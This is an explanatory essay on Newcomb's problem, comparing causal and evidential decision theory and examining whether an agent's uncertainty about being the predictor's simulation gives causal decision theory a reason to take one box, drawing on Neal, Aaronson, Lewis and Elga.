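# Acausal control and the location of a decision algorithm: can uncertainty about one's copies rescue causal decision theory?

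## Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory and not knowing which copy you are

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Newcomb's problem is its best-known disputed case. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick imagined a being who, as far as you know, has never predicted one of your choices wrongly, and who has now predicted another.

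Two boxes stand in front of the chooser. One is transparent and holds $1,000; the other is opaque. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a being called the predictor forecast her choice. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put $1,000,000 in it. If he expected her to take both, he left it empty. She knows all of this except which forecast he made, and nothing she does now can change the contents.

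| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But the predictor is nearly always right, so one-boxers usually get the million in the top left cell and two-boxers usually get the thousand in the bottom right. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which of these facts the chooser should act on.

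A smaller debate concerns how the predictor works. A predictor that accurate might run a copy of the chooser. She might then be unsure whether she is the person or the copy, or she might think of herself as a procedure that both carry out. Either thought seems to give someone who cares only about what her choice causes a reason to take one box. Whether it gives her such a reason depends on what causal decision theory is, what its critics think is wrong with it, and how an agent should divide her belief among the places she might be.

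### Two ways of weighing an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both rank acts by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values of the possible outcomes, but they use different probabilities.

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

In the first formula, A is an act, S runs over the relevant states of the world, u is the value of an outcome, and P(S | A) is the agent's credence (her degree of belief) in S given that she does A. An act scores well if learning that she will do it would be good news. In the second formula, due to David Lewis, K runs over "dependency hypotheses", which are complete statements of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Her act cannot affect which K is true, so the weights P(K) are the same for every act she considers. The Stanford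 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several rival versions of the causal formula, which agree about Newcomb's problem.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The derivation below follows Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. For EDT:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

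The first exceeds the second when 2R × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, that is, when R > 0.5005. At R = 0.9 the figures are $900,000 and $101,000. For CDT, let q be the chooser's credence that the million is in the box:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

R does not appear. A follower of CDT takes both boxes at any accuracy, always for the same $1,000.

The theories recommend different choices even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks he was wrong, and notes that philosophers often set the predictor's accuracy at only 90%.

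The threshold applies only if R is the chooser's own credence that the forecast is right, given her act and everything else she knows. A predictor's good track record does not guarantee this. Neal takes an example from a published vignette in which the predictor is right 99% of the time and asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no evidence about the box, and a follower of EDT would take both boxes too. An agent who learns how the predictor works may therefore no longer be facing Newcomb's problem.

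People hold CDT, despite the million it costs them in Newcomb's problem, mostly because of cases like this one from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. An agent values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. EDT scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so its followers abstain, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. CDT scores smoking one unit higher than abstaining, whether or not she has the gene. Many people find CDT's answer obviously right here. That explains much of what follows, since the aim is often a theory whose followers take one box without also choosing badly in medical cases, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via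 modified anthropics?*

### The case against causal decision theory

The older complaint against causal decision theory is that one-boxers get rich and two-boxers do not, as both can predict. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, phrased it as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He was a two-boxer, and he answered that two-boxers never had the option of a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket is not a way to become rich. On this account, a one-boxer who got the million could have taken $1,001,000 instead.

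Lewis did not think this would move his opponents. He had hoped to show that defenders of every decision theory must admit that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, but the argument fails for EDT. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for those he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If people believe him, choosing that way becomes excellent evidence of a million and is therefore rational by EDT's standard, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can still deny that irrational choices are ever foreseeably rewarded, while two-boxers can still maintain that they sometimes are.

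Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds the two-boxers' reply unsatisfying because it shows only that their position is consistent. He gives more weight to a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which followers of EDT end up poorer. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of EDT then backs the Red Sox every time, since she would rather win $2 than $1 if she is going to win, and lose $1 than $2 if she is going to lose. She can expect to finish $7 down. A follower of CDT ignores the tip, backs the Yankees and can expect to finish $7 up. The taunt still has some force in Newcomb's problem, but it is a poor general argument for EDT.

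The baseball bettor would have done well to commit herself to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke, and this suggests a better objection to CDT. By purely causal reasoning, an agent who hears about the boxes before the predictor examines her should commit irrevocably to one-boxing if she can, because the commitment would cause the million to be there. If she can't, CDT recommends taking both boxes when she reaches them, even though she wanted to be bound to taking one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can reply that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but that the act itself is still irrational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has some sympathy with the idea that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves, in which case they would take one box whenever they knew of the set-up in time. Meacham objects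 to excusing a theory in this way. An agent who can bind herself faces a different decision, and her success doesn't help an agent who cannot.

Meacham considers a predictor who makes his forecast before the chooser is born. No commitment of hers can then cause the million to be in the box, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes even if she can bind herself at any moment of her life. If "the policy she would have wanted beforehand" is to mean one-boxing in every version of the problem, it therefore needs a definition that does not depend on causes. Cooper and colleagues define the ex ante optimal policy evidentially, as the way of choosing with the highest expected value when judged before the agent is in the situation, counting everything that varies with the policy, whether or not the policy causes it. With a predictor who is 75% accurate, a policy of one-boxing has an expected value of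 $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $251,000.

A committed causalist can reject that standard because it counts the correlations she considers irrelevant. It is still useful for comparison, since we can ask whether CDT, given the right beliefs about where the agent is, ever leads to the same choices. We can answer that without settling whether it is rational to take one box or both.

### A prediction made by a twin

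Newcomb's problem can arise without a being with special powers. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who reason alike sit in separate cells. Each may take a visible $1,000, and each will receive $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves her own $1,000. Neither can affect what the other does, so a follower of CDT takes the $1,000. A follower of EDT leaves it if she thinks they are likely enough to choose alike. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem, with the other's choice serving as the prediction of her own, and he derived the same threshold of 0.5005.

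In the same paper, Lewis remarked that the best way to predict someone is by simulation, which means building a replica of her, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and watching what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. Lewis would still take the thousand, however alike the two prisoners were. But if the replica reasons just as the chooser does, she can ask whether she is the original or the replica, and neither formula above includes that question.

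### Believing that one is somewhere

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. They differ from beliefs about what the world as a whole is like, because someone could have a complete and correct set of those and still not know what day it is. The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced to philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

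Elga argues that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would still feel the same to her, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, and 1/2 is the right credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. So "heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally likely, and each gets 1/3. The opposing argument is that Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake, so she learns nothing new when she does, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

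| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The names "thirding" and "halfing" also apply to the general rules, even when the credences aren't thirds or halves. Thirding, also known as the self-indication assumption (SIA), gives each possible location credence in proportion to the expected number of instances of the agent there. Halfing keeps the prior odds between possible worlds and divides each world's credence among the instances in it. If tails meant 99 wakings, a thirder would wake with a credence of 1/100 in heads, and a halfer would stay at 1/2.

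Both rules have problems. The thirder changes her credence in heads between Sunday and Monday without learning anything new about the world, a consequence that Elga accepts and finds surprising. If someone tells the halfer that it is Monday and she updates in the ordinary way, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, but decision theorists cannot wait for an answer, because an agent who may be one of several copies needs some such weights before she can work out what her choice is likely to cause.

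### One instance, or the algorithm

Beauty reasons in the same way from the same evidence on Monday and on Tuesday, so both times she runs the same decision algorithm, a procedure that takes an agent's situation, beliefs and aims and returns a choice. Each waking is an instance of the algorithm, meaning a particular physical process that runs it at a particular place and time. A chooser and her perfect replica are also two instances of one algorithm. Discussions often conflate two quite different conclusions that the chooser might draw from this.

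She might conclude that she is one of the instances but does not know which. Her choice then causes only what that one instance does. As Cooper and colleagues point out, an agent who might be the predictor's simulation can influence either the physical act or the prediction, but not both. She lacks self-locating knowledge, and thirding and halfing are rival ways of assigning probabilities without it.

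Or she might conclude that she is the algorithm, present wherever anything runs it. Then her decision fixes both the act and the prediction, and it makes no sense to ask which copy she is. This is roughly the idea behind functional decision theory, and it gives her acausal control, the supposed power to settle facts by a choice that does not cause them. She may still not know which physical systems run the algorithm, but that is a question about what the world contains, and no rule for dividing credence among her possible locations will answer it.

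The twins' case shows how much the two conclusions can differ. Suppose the twins are exact copies, neither knows which cell she is in, and each cares only about her own money. If a twin is a single instance, taking the thousand leaves her $1,000 better off in either cell, so CDT still advises taking it. Uncertainty about her location would favour leaving the money only if she cared about a particular prisoner, such as the one in the left-hand cell, whether or not she was that prisoner. If she is the algorithm, her one output determines what both prisoners do. Either both leave the money and get a million each, or both take it and get a thousand each, so leaving it is better by $999,000 for each prisoner.

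That last calculation assumes that the other prisoner is an instance of the chooser's algorithm. This is easy to grant for an atom-for-atom duplicate. It is harder to grant for Lewis's beads on an abacus, which replicate the chooser only through what he called "some complicated isomorphism", a mapping from bead positions to steps in her reasoning. Someone who takes herself to be the algorithm has to know whether such a mapping is enough to make the beads an instance of it before she can say whether her choice controls what they do.

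## You might be the simulation: a causal reason to take one box

Someone who thinks of herself as a single instance of her decision algorithm can find a reason to take one box without first settling what counts as running that algorithm. The predictor only has to forecast her choice by simulating her well enough that the simulation can't tell from its experience that it is one.

The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, by a mathematics student who came up with the idea without knowing of earlier versions, describes the order of events. The predictor scans the real chooser and runs a simulation of her. The simulation sits in front of simulated boxes, is told that the predictor has already made his forecast, and chooses. The predictor then fills the real boxes to match that choice, and the real chooser chooses last. No effect comes before its cause, and a chooser who cannot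 tell which of the two choices she is making has to consider the consequences of both.

### Aaronson's argument and Neal's

At least four people seem to have arrived at this argument independently. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recalls writing a paper on it about twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the argument in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, and a blogger called Count Iblis made it a month later. In his 2026 paper, Neal finds it strange that earlier writers, including Lewis, described prediction by replica without noticing that the chooser might be the replica.

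Aaronson's version defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By this definition a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. He then argues that the predictor needs such a simulation. He imagines a chooser whose mind wanders from the boxes to a summer camp, an irritating counsellor and some confiscated candy bars. She counts the letters in three of the names, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee that, the predictor has to know about the camp and the candy. Since a chooser could base her decision on anything, Aaronson calls predicting it "you-complete", by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, where a fast method for one would yield a fast method for a whole class. Anyone who can reliably predict how many boxes you will take can predict everything else about you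 too.

The post gives two explanations of why you should then take one box, and they are in tension. The first is that you exist both in your own head and in the predictor's, and a single decision covers both. The second is that you can't know which of the two you are. A reader joked that he would take one simulated box so that the real him could take both real ones. Aaronson answered that the real him would also take only one, being "the same" person. That answer fits the view that you are the algorithm. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson later gave a plainly causal version, in which you will cause the predictor to leave out the million if you are the simulation and choose both boxes. His essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) is somewhere between the two views, describing two entities separated in space and time that are nevertheless "tethered together" and have common interests.

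Neal's argument doesn't need a special link between the simulated chooser and the flesh-and-blood chooser. They are two people who make two decisions, and each decision has its own ordinary effects. One reply to *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* compares this to knowing from family lore that you are descended from someone famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Nobody thinks causal decision theory breaks down for people in that position, and uncertainty about being a simulation is a more drastic form of the same uncertainty about who you are.

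In the 2006 paper, Neal also answers Nozick's story of a friend who can see into the boxes from behind and would surely advise taking both. He replies that the chooser may be in a simulation that does not include the friend, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one. That advice is right if the friend might be simulated too. But a friend who knew he was looking into the real boxes would know that the chooser beside him was real, and would still tell her to take both.

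### What the choice is worth

The 2026 paper calculates the payoffs. The table assumes that the chooser wants the flesh-and-blood person to have the money, whether she is that person or the simulation. Each figure is the amount the flesh-and-blood person receives.

| | You are real; the simulation took one | You are real; the simulation took both | You are simulated; the real you will take one | You are simulated; the real you will take both |
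|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is now better only in the two columns on the left, and it is far worse in the two on the right. Neither act dominates the other, so a follower of CDT has to weigh the columns by her credences.

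Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. The gain from taking one box is the same in both columns on the left, and the same in both on the right, so it doesn't matter what she expects the other instance to do:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

If the predictor runs exactly one simulation, there are two instances of you in the same world, and thirding and halfing both give s = 1/2. The gain from taking one box is then $500,000 − $500 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

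The argument also works with credences far below 1/2. The expression is positive whenever s × 1,001,000 exceeds 1,000, i.e. when s is greater than 1/1001. A chooser who thinks it 99.8% likely that she is the real person rather than the simulation should still take one box.

This tolerance comes from the sums Newcomb chose. The threshold is the smaller prize divided by the sum of the two prizes. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb’s Paradox* uses an automaton that collects puppies. Box B always holds one puppy, and box A holds three if the predictor foresaw that the automaton would open only A, and one otherwise. Opening only A gains two puppies if the automaton is the simulation and loses one if it is not, so the threshold is 1/3. A credence of 1/2 still exceeds this threshold, but by a smaller margin than in Newcomb's version.

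EDT and CDT recommend the same choice but value it differently. Neal calculates the evidential gain from taking one box as $999,000 × R, where R is the probability that the two instances choose alike. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the causal gain of $499,500. CDT counts only the effect of the chooser's one decision, while EDT also counts what her decision suggests about the other instance's. If R were 1/2, her choice would be no evidence about the other instance, and the two theories would agree on the gain. Both recommend one box at any positive R, so this version of the problem cannot help anyone decide between them.

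Neal assumes that the chooser knows how the predictor works, but she could be much less sure. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that there is a simulation she could be. If she is a halfer, her credence that she is that simulation is 0.5%, and one-boxing has an expected gain of about $4,000. If she is a thirder, her credence is just under 1%, and the expected gain is about $8,900. Taking both boxes is justified only if she is at least 99.8% sure that there is no such simulation as a halfer, or 99.9% sure as a thirder.

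The idea also applies to counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks the agent for $100. On heads he pays her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on tails. An agent who hears the request seems to have no causal reason to pay, since the coin has already landed and paying will gain her nothing. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* supposes that the predictor runs a simulation only after heads. Whoever hears the request is then either the real agent after tails or the simulated agent after heads. If she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, the expected gain from paying is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950, so a follower of CDT pays.

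### Three simulations and a vote

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and go with the majority. Neal works through a case with three. Each of the four instances, three simulated and one real, takes one box with the same probability p, using its own independent source of chance. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the flesh-and-blood chooser can expect to receive

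1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p)

The best value of p, the probability of taking one box, is about 0.99983. It yields an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is possible because the forecast follows the majority of the simulations, so a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change it. If every simulation is nearly certain to take one box, the real chooser can occasionally take both and collect the extra $1,000 with almost no risk to the million. With only one simulation, its choice alone determines the forecast, and the best p is exactly 1.

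A chooser inside the situation can find the same answer by causal reasoning. She has credence 1/4 that she is real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. She has credence 3/4 that she is one of the simulations, in which case her choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Her gain from taking one box is therefore

−(1/4) × 1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

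This expression is zero at the same p of about 0.99983, so an agent who expects her copies to randomise in that way has no reason to regret either result of her own randomising. The balance is also stable, because the expression is negative at a slightly higher p, which favours taking both boxes, and positive at a slightly lower p, which favours taking one.

Neal concludes from the eight cents that it must be a mistake to treat the real and simulated choosers as a single chooser. Some arguments for one-boxing seem to assume that they are one person, who necessarily makes one choice. If that were so, the vote would always be unanimous and nobody could do better than $1,000,000. The eight-cent improvement depends on the copies sometimes acting differently.

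This is only a partial objection to the view that a chooser is an algorithm. Neal's calculation assumes that all four instances use the same p. Someone who thinks she is the algorithm can say that she chooses p once for all of them, and that each instance then randomizes independently. She would also choose 0.99983. The case does rule out the cruder idea that copies must always perform the same act.

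The same reasoning can also leave the chooser taking both boxes. If she is certain that her copies all take both boxes, then p is 0, no vote is ever close, and her expected gain from taking one box is −$250. She therefore takes both boxes as well, and the real chooser goes home with $1,000. One-boxing looks better as soon as she expects each copy to take one box more often than about once in 6,000 times, but causal reasoning alone does not move her from two-boxing. The problem cannot arise with one simulation, because the expected gain from taking one box is then $499,500 whatever the other instance does.

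### Does near-perfect prediction require simulation?

Neal uses this argument to defend causal decision theory (CDT) in all cases. He argues that one should take both boxes against a moderately accurate predictor, which could work from statistics about categories of people. A nearly perfect predictor, in his view, would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and then one should take one box. CDT recommends the act he favours in each case. If he is right, many people's inclination to take one box when the predictor never errs is no evidence against CDT, because any predictor that accurate would give the chooser a causal reason to take one box. Neal adds that this makes functional decision theory superfluous, since even in the case that suits it best, CDT already recommends the same act.

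Much depends on the premise that near-perfect prediction requires simulation. Neal argues that some people's choices depend on small accidents, such as whether a particular memory surfaces or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. A predictor who is right 9,999 times in 10,000 has to get these people right too. Statistics would not be enough, because the relevant details of one person's brain will differ from those of everyone on whom the predictor has data. The predictor would have to work out what this particular brain will do in this particular room. The 2006 paper adds that, since Nozick had excluded backward causation, anyone who wants the paradox taken seriously should at least hint at how such accuracy could be achieved without backward causation or simulation.

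Aaronson's readers and students suggested that the predictor might not need to simulate the whole person. One reader pointed out that it has to forecast only a single choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the predictor must capture whatever the choice might be sensitive to, and so must create another instance of you, at least at the moment you choose. The same reader then suggested that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it. In the lecture, a student proposed that a limited set of data would usually be enough. Aaronson agreed that this was probably true, and described a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right 70% to 80% of the time and its author could not beat it, although one student kept it to exactly 50%, saying he "just used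 his free will".

These replies distinguish what a chooser could do from what choosers actually do. Aaronson's argument concerns the worst case, since a predictor who is reliable for every possible chooser must be ready for the one who counts letters in the names of candy bars. But a record of several hundred correct forecasts shows only that the predictor can handle the sort of people who have played so far. If nearly all of them had settled opinions about Newcomb's problem, he could have achieved that record by learning their opinions. Neal's figure of 0.9999 would be harder to reach this way, though not obviously impossible, since Neal allows that finer categories would increase accuracy and does not say where the improvement must stop. Aaronson also grants that a predictor who was right 90% of the time would still leave a paradox, and his you-complete argument does not explain how to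 resolve it.

So high accuracy does not prove that the predictor uses simulation, and low accuracy does not rule it out. Neal mentions a predictor who simulates almost perfectly but employs a careless assistant to fill the boxes. Suppose the assistant fills them wrongly 30% of the time. A simulated chooser who takes one box then raises the probability of the million from 30% to 70%, which is worth $400,000. If the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real, her expected gain from one-boxing is $200,000 − $500 = $199,500, and CDT still recommends it. CDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor works, and his success rate is at best a clue to that.

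### Could you be the thing in the computer?

Even a perfect simulation gives the chooser a reason to take one box only if she might be the simulation. Neal bases this possibility on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is true, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person thinking about the boxes is conscious and cannot tell from its thoughts that it is not the original.

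Many philosophers reject functionalism. Neal considers the possibility that the simulation would be what they call a zombie, something that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. The chooser knows that she has experiences, so in that case she could infer that she is not the simulation. Neal thinks she should then take both boxes, as she should against a predictor who uses categories. So the right number of boxes depends, oddly, on a disputed question about consciousness.

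Someone who reasons this way will also do badly. An accurate zombie goes through the same steps, reports that it is conscious and therefore real, and takes both boxes. The predictor sees this and leaves the opaque box empty. A follower of CDT can answer that she could not have prevented this, but that is the usual defense of two-boxing, which the simulation argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

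Because the threshold is low, even a 1% chance that functionalism is true is enough to make one-boxing the better bet for a chooser who is sure that the predictor has run a simulation. Such a chooser should take both boxes only if they are nearly certain that the simulation isn't conscious. This, too, depends on the thousand-to-one ratio of the prizes. At the puppy collector's stakes, a 1% chance of functionalism would fall far below the threshold of 1/3.

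### Copying a brain and copying a program

In a world that obeyed classical physics, the predictor could in principle build such a simulation by measuring every molecule in the chooser and in the sealed room where she will deliberate, then computing what happens next. He would have to finish the computation before she starts deliberating. Neal suggests using a faster computer or, failing that, a strong gravitational field to slow time for the chooser on her way to the boxes.

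To predict Bob, Alice would find it harder to get the necessary information out of him than to get enough computing power. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* points out that she needs only a little more computing power than Bob has. By the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state while leaving the original undisturbed, so an exact duplicate of a living brain is impossible even in principle.

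The predictor may not need an exact duplicate. If thought depends only on coarse features of the brain, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons, he could measure those and ignore the rest. If it also depends on microscopic details that nobody can copy, he will fail to predict some choices. Aaronson regards this as an empirical question, and the 2013 essay explores the possibility that human minds cannot be copied at all. Experiments so far are far from settling it. In one that the essay describes, researchers used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60% of the time, less often than Aaronson's key-guessing program, which used no scans.

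Neal guesses that one could in principle create a conscious being very like the chooser, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently. He calls the obstacles to accurately simulating a human being almost certainly insurmountable. This weakens his larger claim in one respect, because the near-perfect predictor that was supposed to vindicate one-boxing will probably never exist for human choosers. The causal argument still holds, because R does not appear in the formula for the gain. A mediocre copy provides the same $499,500 as a perfect one, as long as it cannot tell that it is a copy. If it could tell, because its surroundings had visible flaws, the copy should take one box and the human chooser, seeing no flaws, should take both, so the predictor would be wrong about her.

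There might be models that are more detailed than a table of statistics and predict well, but aren't conscious as a copy would be. Neal acknowledges that nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether such models exist. If they do, a follower of CDT would still take both boxes against these near-perfect predictors and get only $1,000, and functional decision theory would add something to CDT.

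None of the physical difficulties apply to a chooser that is a program on an ordinary digital computer, because engineers design such machines so that their states can be copied exactly. Neal observes that a predictor could run a duplicate of the program on a faster machine, in an identical artificial environment, and forecast its choice perfectly. The automaton in Constructor Theory's version is such a chooser. It and its simulation have the same instructions and inputs, so neither can work out which it is, and both open one box. An automaton without experiences has none that could rule out its being the simulation, so the argument does not seem to need functionalism here either.

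Neal doubts that the answer for such a program must also be the answer for a human being. Perfect copying, unlike imperfect copying, raises the question of whether two computers running the same program on the same inputs produce two conscious beings or only one. If they produce two, Neal asks whether a single computer that performs every operation twice, to guard against hardware faults, also produces two. If they produce one, he asks whether a barely perceptible difference in the colours of one environment would split it into two. The calculation in favour of one box assigns credence 1/2 to each of two possible locations, and it is unclear what those credences are about if there is only one being.

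## Why two-boxers say the uncertainty changes nothing

A two-boxer can accept the arithmetic of the simulation argument and still take both boxes. One-boxing yields the $499,500 gain only if the chooser thinks she may be the simulation and if, as the simulation, she would care what the person being simulated receives. Two-boxers can deny either condition. They can also say that Newcomb's problem was never about simulations and that many predictors would not use them.

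### What the story stipulates

Nozick's predictor finishes his work before the chooser begins to deliberate. Neal also requires this for a genuine Newcomb problem. In his version, the chooser enters a deliberation room after the boxes are filled and has ample time, pencil and paper, so nothing she thinks there can affect the contents. She must also believe that she knows everything about the set-up except the prediction, on evidence so strong that she ignores the possibility of error. Someone who thinks her choice may settle what goes into the real box does not meet that condition. A two-boxer can say that she faces a different problem, in which taking one box may well be right. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* said flatly that there is no conundrum if the predictor acts after you choose.

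Neal concedes that one could read the problem this way, but adds that nobody could then face a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor, since he thinks only simulation could achieve such accuracy. This concession helps a two-boxer who agrees with him about simulation less than it seems to. She can apply the name "Newcomb's problem" only to cases with mediocre predictors, and she does not object to one-boxing in the case where people find it most tempting. A two-boxer who thinks near-perfect prediction is possible without a conscious copy does not have to accept either limit.

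The two-boxer could also stipulate that the chooser is certain of being real. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, but an accurate simulation would be just as certain and, like the accurate zombie, would also take both. No stipulation about the boxes can settle whether that certainty is reasonable.

Neal sets aside the further doubt that the whole scenario might be a simulation, with no real chooser and no money, although he thinks this doubt would be a major one in reality. It doesn't help the two-boxer, because in a simulation neither choice makes anyone richer or poorer. The doubt lowers the stakes without changing which choice is better.

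### A predictor who only keeps statistics

Many imaginable predictors could forecast a choice without running a copy of anyone. Cooper and colleagues mention one who reads the chooser's DNA at birth. As with Meacham's predictor, the chooser could not make any commitment early enough to affect the forecast. To find a causal reason to one-box, she would have to imagine choosing her own genes before she was born.

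Neal describes a predictor that someone with ample money and few scruples could set up today. The predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. He then needs to know how often the people in each category take one box. Asking them would be unreliable, so he puts a sample of people through what they believe is a real game, with bribed witnesses vouching for a track record he does not yet have. If the resulting statistics support the accuracy he advertised, he can start making real predictions. If they don't, he repeats the trial with a new sample and advertises a lower figure.

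Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, he correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can make these rates equal by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger. He then correctly predicts 77% of each group.

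This is a Newcomb problem only if the chooser's own credence in the forecast also depends on her choice in the right way. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice tells her nothing more, as with the philosophy student who could work out that her box was empty. But she may not know her category, especially if it depends on brain volume or a gene variant. Her credence that the forecast is right, given that she takes one box, is then

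Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of people in category i, qᵢ is the fraction of them who take one box, and pᵢ is the probability that the predictor forecasts one box for them. In the example this is (0.139 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.55 × 0.2) / 0.15, or 0.77, which is the predictor's actual accuracy. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $770,000 and taking both is worth $231,000, so its followers take one. Taking both is still better by $1,000 under CDT.

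Real people know a great deal about themselves, which could spoil the set-up. A chooser who thinks of an unusually clever argument for two-boxing may doubt that anyone could have predicted it from her height and birthplace. Neal replies that the predictor can keep his categories secret, or make them narrow enough that her oddities are common within them. He doesn't insist that anyone could make this work in practice, only that we can easily imagine it without magic or future technology.

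An experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 came fairly close. They told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier choices in the session and predicted their next one. They also said that 92% of previous participants who took only the uncertain box had found a bonus in it, against 17% of those who took both. The program did not exist, but 65% of the subjects took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from the subjects' earlier answers. Neal notes that this figure probably overstates such a rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people, and that the stakes were only about a dollar.

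Two-boxers can still use the experiment to support their view. Most people in it took one box even though nothing in the story about the program suggested that it contained a copy of anyone. The thought that they might be inside the program probably did not attract them to one-boxing, so a causal argument that depends on that thought leaves much of the ordinary appeal of one-boxing unexplained.

### One forecast for everyone

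Neal would take both boxes against the predictor with categories, and his argument starts from the smoking case. Defenders of EDT often give the "tickle defence", that a smoker who notices her craving has already had the bad news about her health, so smoking adds nothing to it. Neal blocks this defence by supposing that everyone craves cigarettes and knows the facts, and that a lesion that causes cancer also inclines people towards a decision rule that favours smoking. The craving no longer indicates the lesion, so the choice itself is the bad news. Neal thinks one should still smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

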